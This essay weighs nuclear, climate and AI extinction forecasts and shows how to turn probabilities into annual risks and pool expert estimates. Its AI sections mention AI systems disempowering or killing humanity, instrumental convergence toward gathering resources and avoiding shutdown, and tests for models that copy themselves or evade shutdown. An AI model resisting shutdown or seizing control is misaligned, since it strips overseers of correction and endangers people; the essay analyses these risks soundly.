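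It isn't obvious whether to trust superforecasters or specialists more. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts two decades ahead. Specialists know more about the weapons, but people who think nuclear war is likely may also be more inclined to make a career of studying it. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders.

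Older forecasts of nuclear war have sounded more alarming. A 2005 US survey asked 79 security experts how likely a nuclear attack was anywhere in the world within ten years, and their median answer was 20 per cent. No attack occurred, but this does not prove them wrong, because their median answer implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is better evidence, though it rules out less than people think. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent every year, the odds of getting through 81 years without one would have been under 2 per cent, so a figure that high is hard to believe. At 1 per cent a year the odds would have been 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent they would have been 92 per cent, so the record is unsurprising at either rate. It is somewhat weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to observe the alternative,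 but this hardly matters for a war that killed 10 million people, which almost everyone would survive.

The near misses are harder to interpret. In November 1979 computers at the US air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm on little more than a hunch. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the captain of a Soviet submarine, harassed by US warships, may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo, though the story rests mainly on one crewman's memory. Pessimists point out that each of these incidents could have ended in war, while optimists reply that somebody caught the mistake every time. Estimating a probability from them would require knowing how often a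 similar crew or officer would have made the wrong choice, and whether their superiors would have stopped them. Petrov's superiors, for example, could also have checked ground radar.

Conditions have worsened since the FRI study. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Donald Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep the treaty's central limits, and that negotiations on a successor have not begun. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised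 a dialogue on reducing the risk. Kimball calls this useful but "woefully insufficient", since the same countries said the same in 2022 and have held formal talks since 2010 without tangible results.

Nuclear-armed states have also been fighting more. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), three conflicts in 2025 carried a risk of nuclear escalation: the war in Ukraine, the clash between India and Pakistan, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran. A further war with Iran followed in 2026.

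The FRI participants estimated how much various events would change their forecasts. War between Russia and NATO would triple the median participant's estimate of the risk. The median specialist saw a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and the same chance that Iran would have nuclear weapons by then. An invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk, and a nuclear-armed Iran would raise it by half. Summits between hostile powers would not change the median forecast, so the Shenzhen summit would presumably not have reassured the participants. The median specialist thought that a package of six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and regular reviews of safeguards against accidental launch, would halve the risk.

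Many people get their idea of nuclear risk from the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created in 1947 and has kept at 85 seconds to midnight since January 2026. The setting shows that a group of well-informed scientists is more worried than it was a year earlier, but it can't be converted into a probability of disaster. The Clock's board names no particular event and no date by which midnight might come, and it weighs climate change, biological threats and new technology along with nuclear weapons. The hands did not move during the Cuban Missile Crisis, probably the most dangerous fortnight of the Cold War, because the crisis ended before the board could respond.

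A nuclear war that kills millions is far more likely than one that causes extinction. In a larger forecasting tournament that FRI ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4 per cent, and the chance that they would cause extinction at 0.074 per cent. The specialists' figures were 8 and 0.55 per cent. Much of the disagreement was about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) calculated that famine after a full war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would leave about three billion alive. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier modelled the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and found that far less soot would rise high enough to affect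 the climate.

### Climate change

Climate change has already started, so the main forecast is of how severe it will be. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies. According to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), warming would still reach 2.6°C if governments kept their promises to cut emissions. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from the independent group Climate Action Tracker, gives 2.7°C under current policies, with a range of about 2.2 to 3.4°C. The two current-policy figures agree closely, but UNEP uses some of the tracker's data, so they are not wholly separate checks.

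Warming will now exceed the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit, at least for a time. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even on the most ambitious path UNEP still considers possible, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century. To get on that path, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent by 2035, but their pledges add up to cuts of between 11 and 15 per cent. According to the summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), every five years of emissions at the current level raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. A failed climate summit or a change of government makes the future somewhat worse, but there is no date after which further action stops helping.

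UNEP's estimate of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, although *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the drop to a change in method. Since the Paris Agreement, countries have also built solar and wind power faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, according to a summary that Desdemona Despair reproduces.

Climate change is already doing serious harm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, concluded in 2022 that it had increased deaths from heat, slowed the growth of farm yields and driven some local populations of animals and plants to extinction. The IPCC estimated that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people live in conditions that make them highly vulnerable to climate change. Between 2010 and 2020, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times as high in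 highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones. Climate Action Tracker puts heat deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 at more than 50,000, though some of those people would have died in a cooler summer too.

In 2014 the World Health Organization estimated that between 2030 and 2050 climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year, from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. That is about five million deaths over the two decades, not counting any from wars or water shortages that warming might make worse. People who fear that climate change will kill millions are therefore probably right, although most of those who die will be poor and the deaths will be spread over many years.

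The best-known case for taking the worst outcomes of climate change seriously, including human extinction, is *Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp of Cambridge University and ten colleagues. The paper did not estimate the chance of extinction, but argued that researchers had neglected it. It also argued that warming could do most of its damage indirectly, by causing famine, disease and war that reinforce one another. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, and the paper calculated that two billion might by 2070. It also described a more speculative danger, that very high levels of carbon dioxide could break up the low clouds that cool the oceans, adding several more degrees of warming.

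Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied that scientists had, if anything, given extreme scenarios too much attention. The figure of two billion assumes high emissions and a fast-growing population, and the world is no longer heading for emissions that high. Modellers found the cloud effect at around 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, nearly three times the present level. The critics seem right about where current policies lead. Kemp's team answered that such outcomes are still plausible enough to study, which is reasonable because 2.8°C is a central estimate and warming could be higher. Even so, neither side has described a convincing way for climate change to kill everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes extinction risks very seriously, estimated by judgement rather than calculation that climate change has about a one in 1,000 chance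 of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

### Artificial intelligence

Estimates for AI vary by a factor of more than 25, and they cover different events.

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, FRI tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, same tournament | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None given | 5% |
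| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |

The survey by AI Impacts, a research group, is the most quoted of these. It invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in journals, and 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent or more.

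The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" makes the event much broader than extinction. The event would include a future in which machines make all the decisions but keep people in comfort, like pets, as well as one in which they kill everyone. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, objects that being disempowered is quite different from being dead, and says his own estimate would be higher than zero if it included both. Reporting the figure as "a 5 per cent chance that AI wipes us out" leaves out disempowerment.

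Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey led by Katja Grace because he thought many of the questions were written from the doomsayers' point of view, and some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outdo humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey gave no mechanism by which extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that busy senior researchers had ignored the invitation. Grace replied that it matters whether most researchers consider the risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question.

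Grace's results also give a stronger reason to doubt the figure. Her team asked another group, chosen at random from the same respondents, for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could do so, so the probability should be no higher. The median was 10 per cent, twice as high. Many respondents evidently had no settled figure and were responding to the wording. The survey does show that a large share of AI researchers don't regard the danger as absurd, which is a weaker finding than a reliable estimate of the risk but still a striking one for any profession.

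*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts on each danger forecast long-term risks, along with dozens of shorter-term questions. They worked in teams and had financial incentives to write persuasive arguments. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups on AI. The AI experts put the chance of an AI disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 per cent, while the superforecasters put it at about 2 per cent.

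Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers, and both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* summarises FRI's later check of its forecasts. On average, the superforecasters had given the AI advances that happened a probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists had given them 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which the superforecasters had given a probability of about 2 per cent and the specialists about 9 per cent.

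The people who gave the figure of 0.38 per cent expected slower progress than occurred, which is a good reason to distrust it. Their error does not prove that the specialists are right about extinction, because fast progress brings any danger closer but does not show whether powerful systems would want to harm people, or could. FRI also found little connection between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term risk.

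Newer surveys have not settled the dispute. In 2025 FRI began repeatedly surveying a panel of more than 300 experts. On average they gave just under a one in four chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts the same year, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps studying the arguments makes people more worried, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

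A University College London survey asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 10.6 per cent were about malicious use, 8.8 per cent about misinformation, 4 per cent about keeping AI under control and 3.4 per cent about existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes that they mostly are not. This may not contradict the evidence above, because respondents could name only one greatest worry, and they may well have chosen a harm that is happening now over one to which they give a 5 per cent chance. As Karanam accepts, the answers show what researchers have on their minds and are not predictions.

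### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the AI industry for years, thinks AI could cause serious disasters but is very unlikely to cause extinction, because people are adaptable and live all over the world. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and law at Oxford, has dismissed extinction talk as science fiction that distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hamiel, who works in security, makes the most useful demand, that anyone predicting extinction should explain how it would happen. He thinks the usual answer, that a superintelligent system would work something out, amounts to magic.

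In a 2025 report, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They found each route extremely difficult. An AI would need to set out to cause extinction, gain control of physical systems and keep going without human help. The researchers could not show that AI would create a threat of extinction, but wrote that they "could not rule out the possibility".

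Hamiel treats "can't rule out" as a formality, since nobody can ever rule anything out. That is a fair complaint against people who turn the phrase into "likely". But the lack of a detailed plan is a weaker argument against AI risk than against asteroid risk, because the worry is about systems that can devise plans people can't. A novice chess player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. The sceptic's best reply is that chess has fixed rules and a small board, whereas killing eight billion people requires factories, materials and time, during which someone would probably notice.

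### What a p(doom) figure means

"P(doom)" is AI researchers' shorthand for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. It expresses a degree of belief, whereas an insurer's estimate of the chance that a 40-year-old will die within a year is based on counting deaths among millions of similar people. We have no comparable data on civilizations that built superintelligence. Hubinger's figure means roughly that he thinks extinction within a decade is more likely than drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

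A personal estimate of AI risk can be sincere and carefully considered and still be badly wrong. It also depends on what the speaker includes. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has said that he personally puts the risk above 50 per cent but quotes a lower figure because other well-informed people disagree with him. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was speaking of things going "really, really badly", which covers a great deal besides extinction, so his 25 per cent and Hubinger's 10 per cent may not conflict. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and has now joined its board, made a conditional claim rather than a prediction. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without much better methods, and thinks most people could then die.

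Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that a 10 per cent estimate of AI catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but outside it sounds like Boeing's head of safety giving the next generation of aircraft a one in ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison works as a complaint about recklessness, since nobody would board the plane, but it misleads about the evidence, because an aircraft engineer could test parts and count failures, whereas the AI estimate is poorly grounded. Such an estimate may be too low as easily as too high, so hearing that the 10 per cent is largely guesswork is no more reason to replace it with zero than with 20.

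A layperson without the time to judge the arguments could defensibly put the probability of human extinction from AI this century anywhere from a few tenths of a per cent to somewhat above 10 per cent. That range is uncomfortably wide, and averaging the estimates would not produce a measurement. Even the lower end is several times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction through nuclear war.

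### What would change the AI estimates

In another FRI project, published in 2024, a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at more than one in five, the sceptics put it at about one in 1,000, and neither group changed its estimate much. The organisers then asked what the groups could learn by 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The most useful answer was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, though even that would close only a small part of the gap. Much of the disagreement was about how strange the world is likely to get and how fast, which no single test can settle.

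In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would stop them. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

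This fits with Hubinger's judgment in September that current models are low-risk. He fears systems that nobody has built yet, so good news about today's models is weak evidence about his estimate. A layperson would learn more from whether companies find ways to check what a much stronger model is trying to do, and whether they hold such a model back if they can't. METR's reassurance is also short-lived, because it depends on limits that the companies are working to remove.

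## How to tell whether worry is proportionate

Worry is proportionate when its strength matches how likely and how bad an outcome is, given the worrier's evidence. No scale converts a probability into an amount of worry, but people can express a catastrophic risk as a chance of dying this year and compare how they feel about it with how they feel about the ordinary dangers they have lived with all their lives. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to say exactly what the worry is about, or to choose between experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 200.

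### Name the event and the period

A frightened parent who asks "What if they are right?" can't estimate the probability until she decides what they would be right about, and by when. "AI causes human extinction before the end of 2036" is specific enough to have a probability, even if nobody knows what it is.

Worries about one event tend to lead to worries about another. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* (2023) is a content writer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI risk. She first worried that a chatbot would take her job. Then she read up on the subject, came across an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, and was soon worrying that AI would kill her. A chatbot's ability to write passable copy is good evidence that her job is at risk, but very weak evidence that her life is in danger.

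Leaving out the time period causes just as much confusion. The 5 per cent from the AI Impacts survey, for example, has no stated period. Spread over ten years it is about 0.5 per cent a year, and over a century about 0.05 per cent.

### Turn the probability into a risk per year

Suppose the risk is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 minus the annual risk, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. If p is the probability of disaster over the whole period, then:

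annual risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

A 10 per cent chance over ten years is an annual risk of about 1.05 per cent, because the tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895. Dividing 10 by 10 gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut fails when the probability is high. A 90 per cent chance over ten years is about 21 per cent a year, whereas dividing by ten gives 9.

For ordinary risks, *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the chance that an American of a given age will die of any cause within a year, at 2024 death rates. At 40 it is 0.22 per cent, about one in 460 (0.29 per cent for men and 0.15 for women). It is lowest at age ten, about one in 10,000, and passes 1 per cent at 62.

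| Estimate of extinction from AI | Annual risk | Age at which an American has the same chance of dying from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in 10 years (the bottom of Hubinger's range) | 1.05% | 62 |
| 10% in 30 years (the bottom of Hinton's range) | 0.35% | 49 |
| 3% over 77 years (AI specialists in the FRI tournament) | 0.04% | 15 |
| 0.38% over 77 years (superforecasters in the same tournament) | 0.005% | None: it is half the risk at age 10 |

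If Hubinger is right, AI is nearly five times as likely to kill a 40-year-old in an average year as everything else put together, and her total risk of dying is about the same as a 65-year-old's. The superforecasters' estimate would increase her ordinary risk by only about a fiftieth.

These are averages, and the danger is unlikely to be spread evenly. Hubinger, for example, worries mainly about future models. If there were no danger for the next two years, the risk in each of the remaining eight would have to be about 1.3 per cent to give the same total.

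The nuclear specialists estimated a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people before 2045. That comes to 0.24 per cent a year over 21 years, slightly more than a 40-year-old's annual risk of dying from all causes. But most people would survive most nuclear wars, so to find her own risk, she needs to multiply the 0.24 per cent by her chance of dying in such a war.

If the war killed 10 million people, chosen at random from eight billion, her chance of dying in it would be one in 800. If it killed a tenth of humanity, her chance would be one in ten, and if five billion people starved in a nuclear winter, it would be more than six in ten. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives these outcomes weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Her overall chance of dying if war came would be about 9 per cent, which makes her annual risk about 0.02 per cent, or a tenth of her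 ordinary risk. Two-thirds of that comes from the worst case, although she considers it the least likely. The risk would be higher for somebody living near a missile base and lower for somebody in rural New Zealand.

This method works least well for climate change. The World Health Organization's estimate of 250,000 extra deaths a year works out at about 0.003 per cent of the world's population. But that average combines people with very different risks, such as a farming family facing drought and an office worker in an air-conditioned building. Most people in rich countries will find that climate change is unlikely to kill them in any given year, but they may well have known that already and been worried about other people.

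### Combine sources that disagree

Restated as a chance per decade, Hubinger's estimate is 10 per cent and the superforecasters' is about 0.05 per cent. The parent can combine them in either of two common ways.

The obvious way to combine probabilities of 10 per cent and 0.05 per cent is to average them, which gives about 5 per cent. Another way is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1,999. The square root of 9 times 1,999 is about 134, so the combined odds are 1 to 134, or about 0.7 per cent.

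The plain average is about 0.5 per cent a year, more than twice the ordinary risk of death at 40, while the average through odds is about 0.07 per cent, a third of it. With the same view of the evidence, the parent could therefore conclude either that AI is more likely to kill her than everything else combined or that it is a fairly minor addition to her risk.

The plain average is clearly right if one source is correct and she can't tell which. If a coin toss has already settled whether the true chance is 10 per cent or 0.05 per cent, and she hasn't seen the coin, her probability should be halfway between the two. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this case, and argues that the odds method can also give inconsistent answers. In its example, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50 per cent to a different outcome and 25 per cent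 to each of the others. Averaging through odds gives every outcome 32.5 per cent, which adds up to less than 100, while the plain average gives each a third.

The essay also points out that a single unreliable source can shift the result of the odds method without limit. If one source puts the chance at 10 per cent and a crank puts it at one in a trillion, the odds method gives about one in three million, while the plain average is 5 per cent.

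But the plain average can be absurd too. A reader of the essay imagined asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million, and one says one in ten. The plain average is about one in 100, which is far too high. The odds method gives about one in 20 million, which is much closer to the truth. Very low estimates sometimes come from people who know how the lottery works, but how low those estimates are barely affects the plain average.

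The odds method also did better on ordinary forecasts. When Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared ways of combining 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about world politics, it beat the plain average. However, those questions were settled fairly quickly, and few can have involved experts who disagreed by a factor of 200. The result is a reason to prefer the odds method in general, but a weak one for forecasts of extinction.

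In *Geometric Pooling*, the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Jonathan Weisberg ask which method of combining people's opinions recovers the evidence behind them. They imagine that you see a coin land heads 70 times in 100 tosses, while someone else sees 30 heads in a separate 100. You would put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 70 per cent, and the other person would put it at about 30. The plain average is 50 per cent, which is what you would both say if you had seen all 200 tosses.

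The plain average does badly if people instead report how likely they think each possible bias of the coin is. It then suggests that the coin is probably strongly biased one way or the other, when the 200 tosses together suggest that it is about fair. Geometric pooling, which for a yes-or-no question is the same as averaging through odds, correctly favours a fair coin, but only with the confidence that 100 tosses would justify. So the better method depends on what people have told you, and Pettigrew and Weisberg note that it can be easier just to ask what they saw.

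Most AI forecasters have read the same arguments but find different ones persuasive. Their estimates are therefore more like rival theories than separate measurements, which favours the plain average. The superforecasters' low figure also doesn't seem to rest on special knowledge, since they badly underestimated progress in AI. On balance, 5 per cent is the more defensible combination of the two estimates, though 0.7 per cent is not unreasonable.

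Whichever method the parent uses, the result depends on whom she includes. Adding a third person who says 0.05 per cent lowers the plain average to about 3.4 per cent, while adding one who says 90 per cent raises it to about 33 per cent. Someone who collects estimates from frightening podcasts can therefore get a frightening average even if the arithmetic is correct. People also change their estimates. A commenter on the forum post complained of having nearly changed careers because the philosopher William MacAskill once put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about 20 per cent, a figure he later cut to below 1 per cent.

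Keeping the range is often more sensible than settling on one number. If the parent would feel and do the same at 0.7 per cent as at 5 per cent, she doesn't need to decide which estimate is right.

### Compare the worry with familiar risks

An annual risk of 0.5 per cent is about the chance that a 54-year-old American will die within the year, and 0.07 per cent is about the chance for a 20-year-old. Most 54-year-olds know that they could die soon, and some have made a will, but few lie awake over it every night. If the parent accepts the higher figure and is terrified every evening, she might ask whether she would expect a healthy friend who had just turned 54 to be as terrified.

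The comparison is useful, but it leaves out most of what makes extinction bad. When a 54-year-old dies, their children, friends and town usually survive. In an extinction none of them do, so the two dangers aren't equally bad even if the chance of dying is the same. The comparison can show that the parent is too afraid for her own life, but not that her fear as a whole is excessive.

She can get a little closer by looking at her daughter's risk. If the girl is ten, her ordinary chance of dying within a year is about one in 10,000. The lower combined estimate, 0.07 per cent a year, is more than seven times that, and Hubinger's figure is more than 100 times. A risk that adds modestly to a middle-aged woman's danger could therefore be by far the largest threat to her child's life. If the estimates are anywhere near right, parents who worry about AI mainly on their children's behalf are responding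 to a real danger.

The superforecasters' 0.005 per cent a year is a tiny risk for any one person, but across eight billion people it averages about 400,000 deaths a year. That is more than the WHO expects from climate change. It is a good reason for governments to spend money on the problem, but not for each person to feel dread in proportion to 400,000 deaths. The average leaves out everyone who would have been born later. People disagree profoundly about how much that loss matters, and no familiar risk involves a comparable one.

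Someone who worries less about a catastrophe than about an ordinary risk of the same size to herself is probably worrying too little, unless she doubts the estimate of the catastrophe's risk. Someone who worries more may be right to, since a catastrophe would also harm other people, but she has to decide how much of the extra worry is for them.

### See whether the worry moves with the evidence

A worry can be proportionate by accident. To find out whether it responds to the facts, a worried person can ask what evidence would make it grow or shrink, and then see whether it changes when that evidence appears.

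The content writer on the forum is an example of how this can fail. She spent a month searching for an article that said "most experts believe", followed by something reassuring, and never found one. She did find an earlier AI Impacts survey and the FRI tournament, and thought the survey was, if anything, reassuring, since the most prominent pessimists had put the risk above 50 per cent. But she kept spending every free second looking for estimates from anyone who sounded credible, and said it was "like having received diagnoses from about 30 different doctors".

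She had correctly concluded early on that the experts disagree. A thirty-first opinion could hardly have changed that, and she admitted that she was skimming much of what she read because she couldn't follow the technical parts. Her search was no longer informing her and had become part of the worry. This doesn't mean she was wrong to be uneasy. A 5 per cent chance of extinction is alarming, and unease may remain fitting for as long as the danger does. But uneasy people don't have to keep searching, and one commenter told her that rumination and feelings of helplessness "aren't required responses to any beliefs about existential risk".

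The same commenter compared asking the forum about AI to going to a Bible study for help with doubts about God and thoughts of Hell. People join a forum partly because they already find its concerns persuasive, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The friends and relatives who thought the writer's fears were ridiculous were no better a sample, since there is no sign that they had looked into the question.

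Another commenter, who had read obsessively about the invasion of Ukraine, found it helpful to ask specific questions, such as what events would come before a nuclear strike. They could then judge some events as bad signs and others as good ones, instead of being afraid of everything. Before opening the next article, a worried person can write down what they would expect to see if the danger were growing and if it were not.

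The FRI participants thought a war between Russia and NATO would affect the risk of nuclear war far more than a summit would. If someone's dread rises sharply after a threatening speech, disappears after a handshake between leaders, and hardly changed when the New START treaty expired, it probably reflects news coverage rather than the danger.

Reassurance needs the same check. One commenter advised the writer to pay for GPT-4, then the leading chatbot, because its embarrassing failures would help her judge how far AI had come. That was fair advice in August 2023, but AI has improved enormously since then, so anyone who took comfort from GPT-4's mistakes should now be less reassured. If they are just as calm as before, the mistakes probably weren't the reason.

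### "Earlier predictions of doom failed"

Many people answer worries about AI by pointing out that prophets of doom have always been wrong. Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards, predicts that history will prove Eliezer Yudkowsky as wrong as Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

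1. People have often predicted that some development would bring catastrophe.
2. Those predictions failed.
3. The prediction that AI will cause extinction is another of the same kind.
4. So it will fail too.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the large number of expected technological apocalypses, and the similar ways in which the predictions spread, need a common explanation. It also concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the pattern.

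Lists of failed predictions can be accurate and still mislead, because people usually make them by looking for failures. A fair list would also include warnings that came true, such as those about tobacco, leaded petrol and the likelihood of another pandemic, and warnings of harm that was avoided because people listened. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, which prevented the worst of the damage, so the warning was not a false alarm.

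Extinction poses a further problem because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of it. Anyone who compiles a list of extinction predictions will therefore find that they failed, whether humanity has been safe all along or very lucky.

This reply doesn't apply to disasters that leave survivors, so it can't defend Ehrlich's failed predictions of famines, which many people would have survived. If humanity had often come close to extinction, we would also expect to see many disasters that killed a large part of the population. There have been few, which is somewhat reassuring. Our survival is weak evidence of safety because we would observe it whether the risk had been high or low, but it is not evidence of danger.

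The argument depends most on its third premise, because the result changes with which predictions count as the same kind. If fears about AI belong with religious prophecies that the world will end on a particular date, the failure rate is 100 per cent. If they belong with worries about new technologies, the record is mixed. Some people who worry about AI would instead compare it with the arrival of a more capable species, and many large animals died out after humans reached their continents. None of these comparisons is obviously right, and people tend to choose the one that suits what they already believe.

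Even if every comparable prediction of catastrophe has failed, that record doesn't justify an estimate of zero for the next one. Suppose there have been 100 such predictions. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one to the number of predictions that came true and two to the total number. That gives one in 102, or about 1 per cent. The rule is crude, and it treats all the predictions as equally likely to come true.

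Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent also thinks the prediction will probably fail. The argument is therefore a serious challenge to people who say doom is nearly certain, but hardly affects Hubinger's position. It is most useful as a starting point for people who can't assess the technical claims, who have good reason to begin with a low estimate for any prophecy of doom and then adjust it according to the evidence about this one.

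### Worries that did not come true

The content writer had worked herself up over so many worst cases in the past that she felt like the boy who cried wolf. People with a similar history might take comfort from research on how often worries come true.

LaFreniere and Newman (2020), in *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, studied 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder, which is marked by excessive worry about many things. For ten days, participants wrote down their worries whenever the researchers prompted them. They reviewed these worries online each night and tracked what happened over 30 days, and independent raters coded the results. The study found that 91.4 per cent of the predictions did not come true, far more than participants had expected. The most common result was that none of a participant's predictions came true. Participants with more false predictions also had fewer symptoms at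 the end of the treatment, which suggests that seeing the evidence helped.

The study covered worries whose outcomes people could check within a month, so we can't use its 91 per cent figure to estimate the chance that a worry about AI is false. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent over ten years, the chance in an average 30-day period is less than 0.09 per cent. Even if a person's 10 per cent estimate were accurate, the worry would almost certainly not come true within the month. It also wouldn't come true if the real chance were zero, so the study's method can't distinguish the two cases.

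Even if the figure did carry over, it wouldn't be reassuring, because it would leave an 8.6 per cent chance of the catastrophe. A chance that size is small for an awkward phone call but enormous for everyone's death. The people in the study also had a disorder that involves worrying too much, so their errors don't show how often other people's worries come true.

The study does apply to the smaller predictions that accompany a large fear. Someone anxious about AI may also expect to lose her job this month, or to be unable to cope if she reads the news. She can write these predictions down and check them. If nearly all turn out to be false, she has learned that she exaggerates everyday dangers when she is alarmed, so the strength of her alarm is a poor guide to the size of the risk from AI. She would still need other evidence to estimate the chance of extinction.

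### The person who feels nothing

People rarely ask whether calm is proportionate, because calm doesn't keep anyone awake. But the test works just as well on the parent's husband.

He too has to name the event and say how likely he thinks it is. If he says 0.05 per cent a decade, his annual risk of dying from it is about half a ten-year-old's annual risk of dying from any cause, and it makes sense that he is not afraid for himself. If he says 5 per cent, he is accepting a risk to his wife at 40 that is more than twice all her other risks of death combined, and he may have bought life insurance because of smaller risks.

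Roughly one American in 8,500 dies on the roads each year, or about 0.012 per cent, and nobody accuses a father of panic for buckling his daughter in on every journey. Even if he averages the experts' estimates as odds, the risk to her from AI is about six times as large. He could fairly answer that a seat belt works, whereas he knows of no way to protect her from AI. That may explain why he does nothing, but it is no reason to think the danger is small.

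Someone who is calm about AI risk can also ask what would worry him. He might be alarmed, for example, if independent testers found that a model could evade shutdown. His calm depends on the evidence if he can name something like that and would notice if it happened, but not if only the disaster itself would change his mind.

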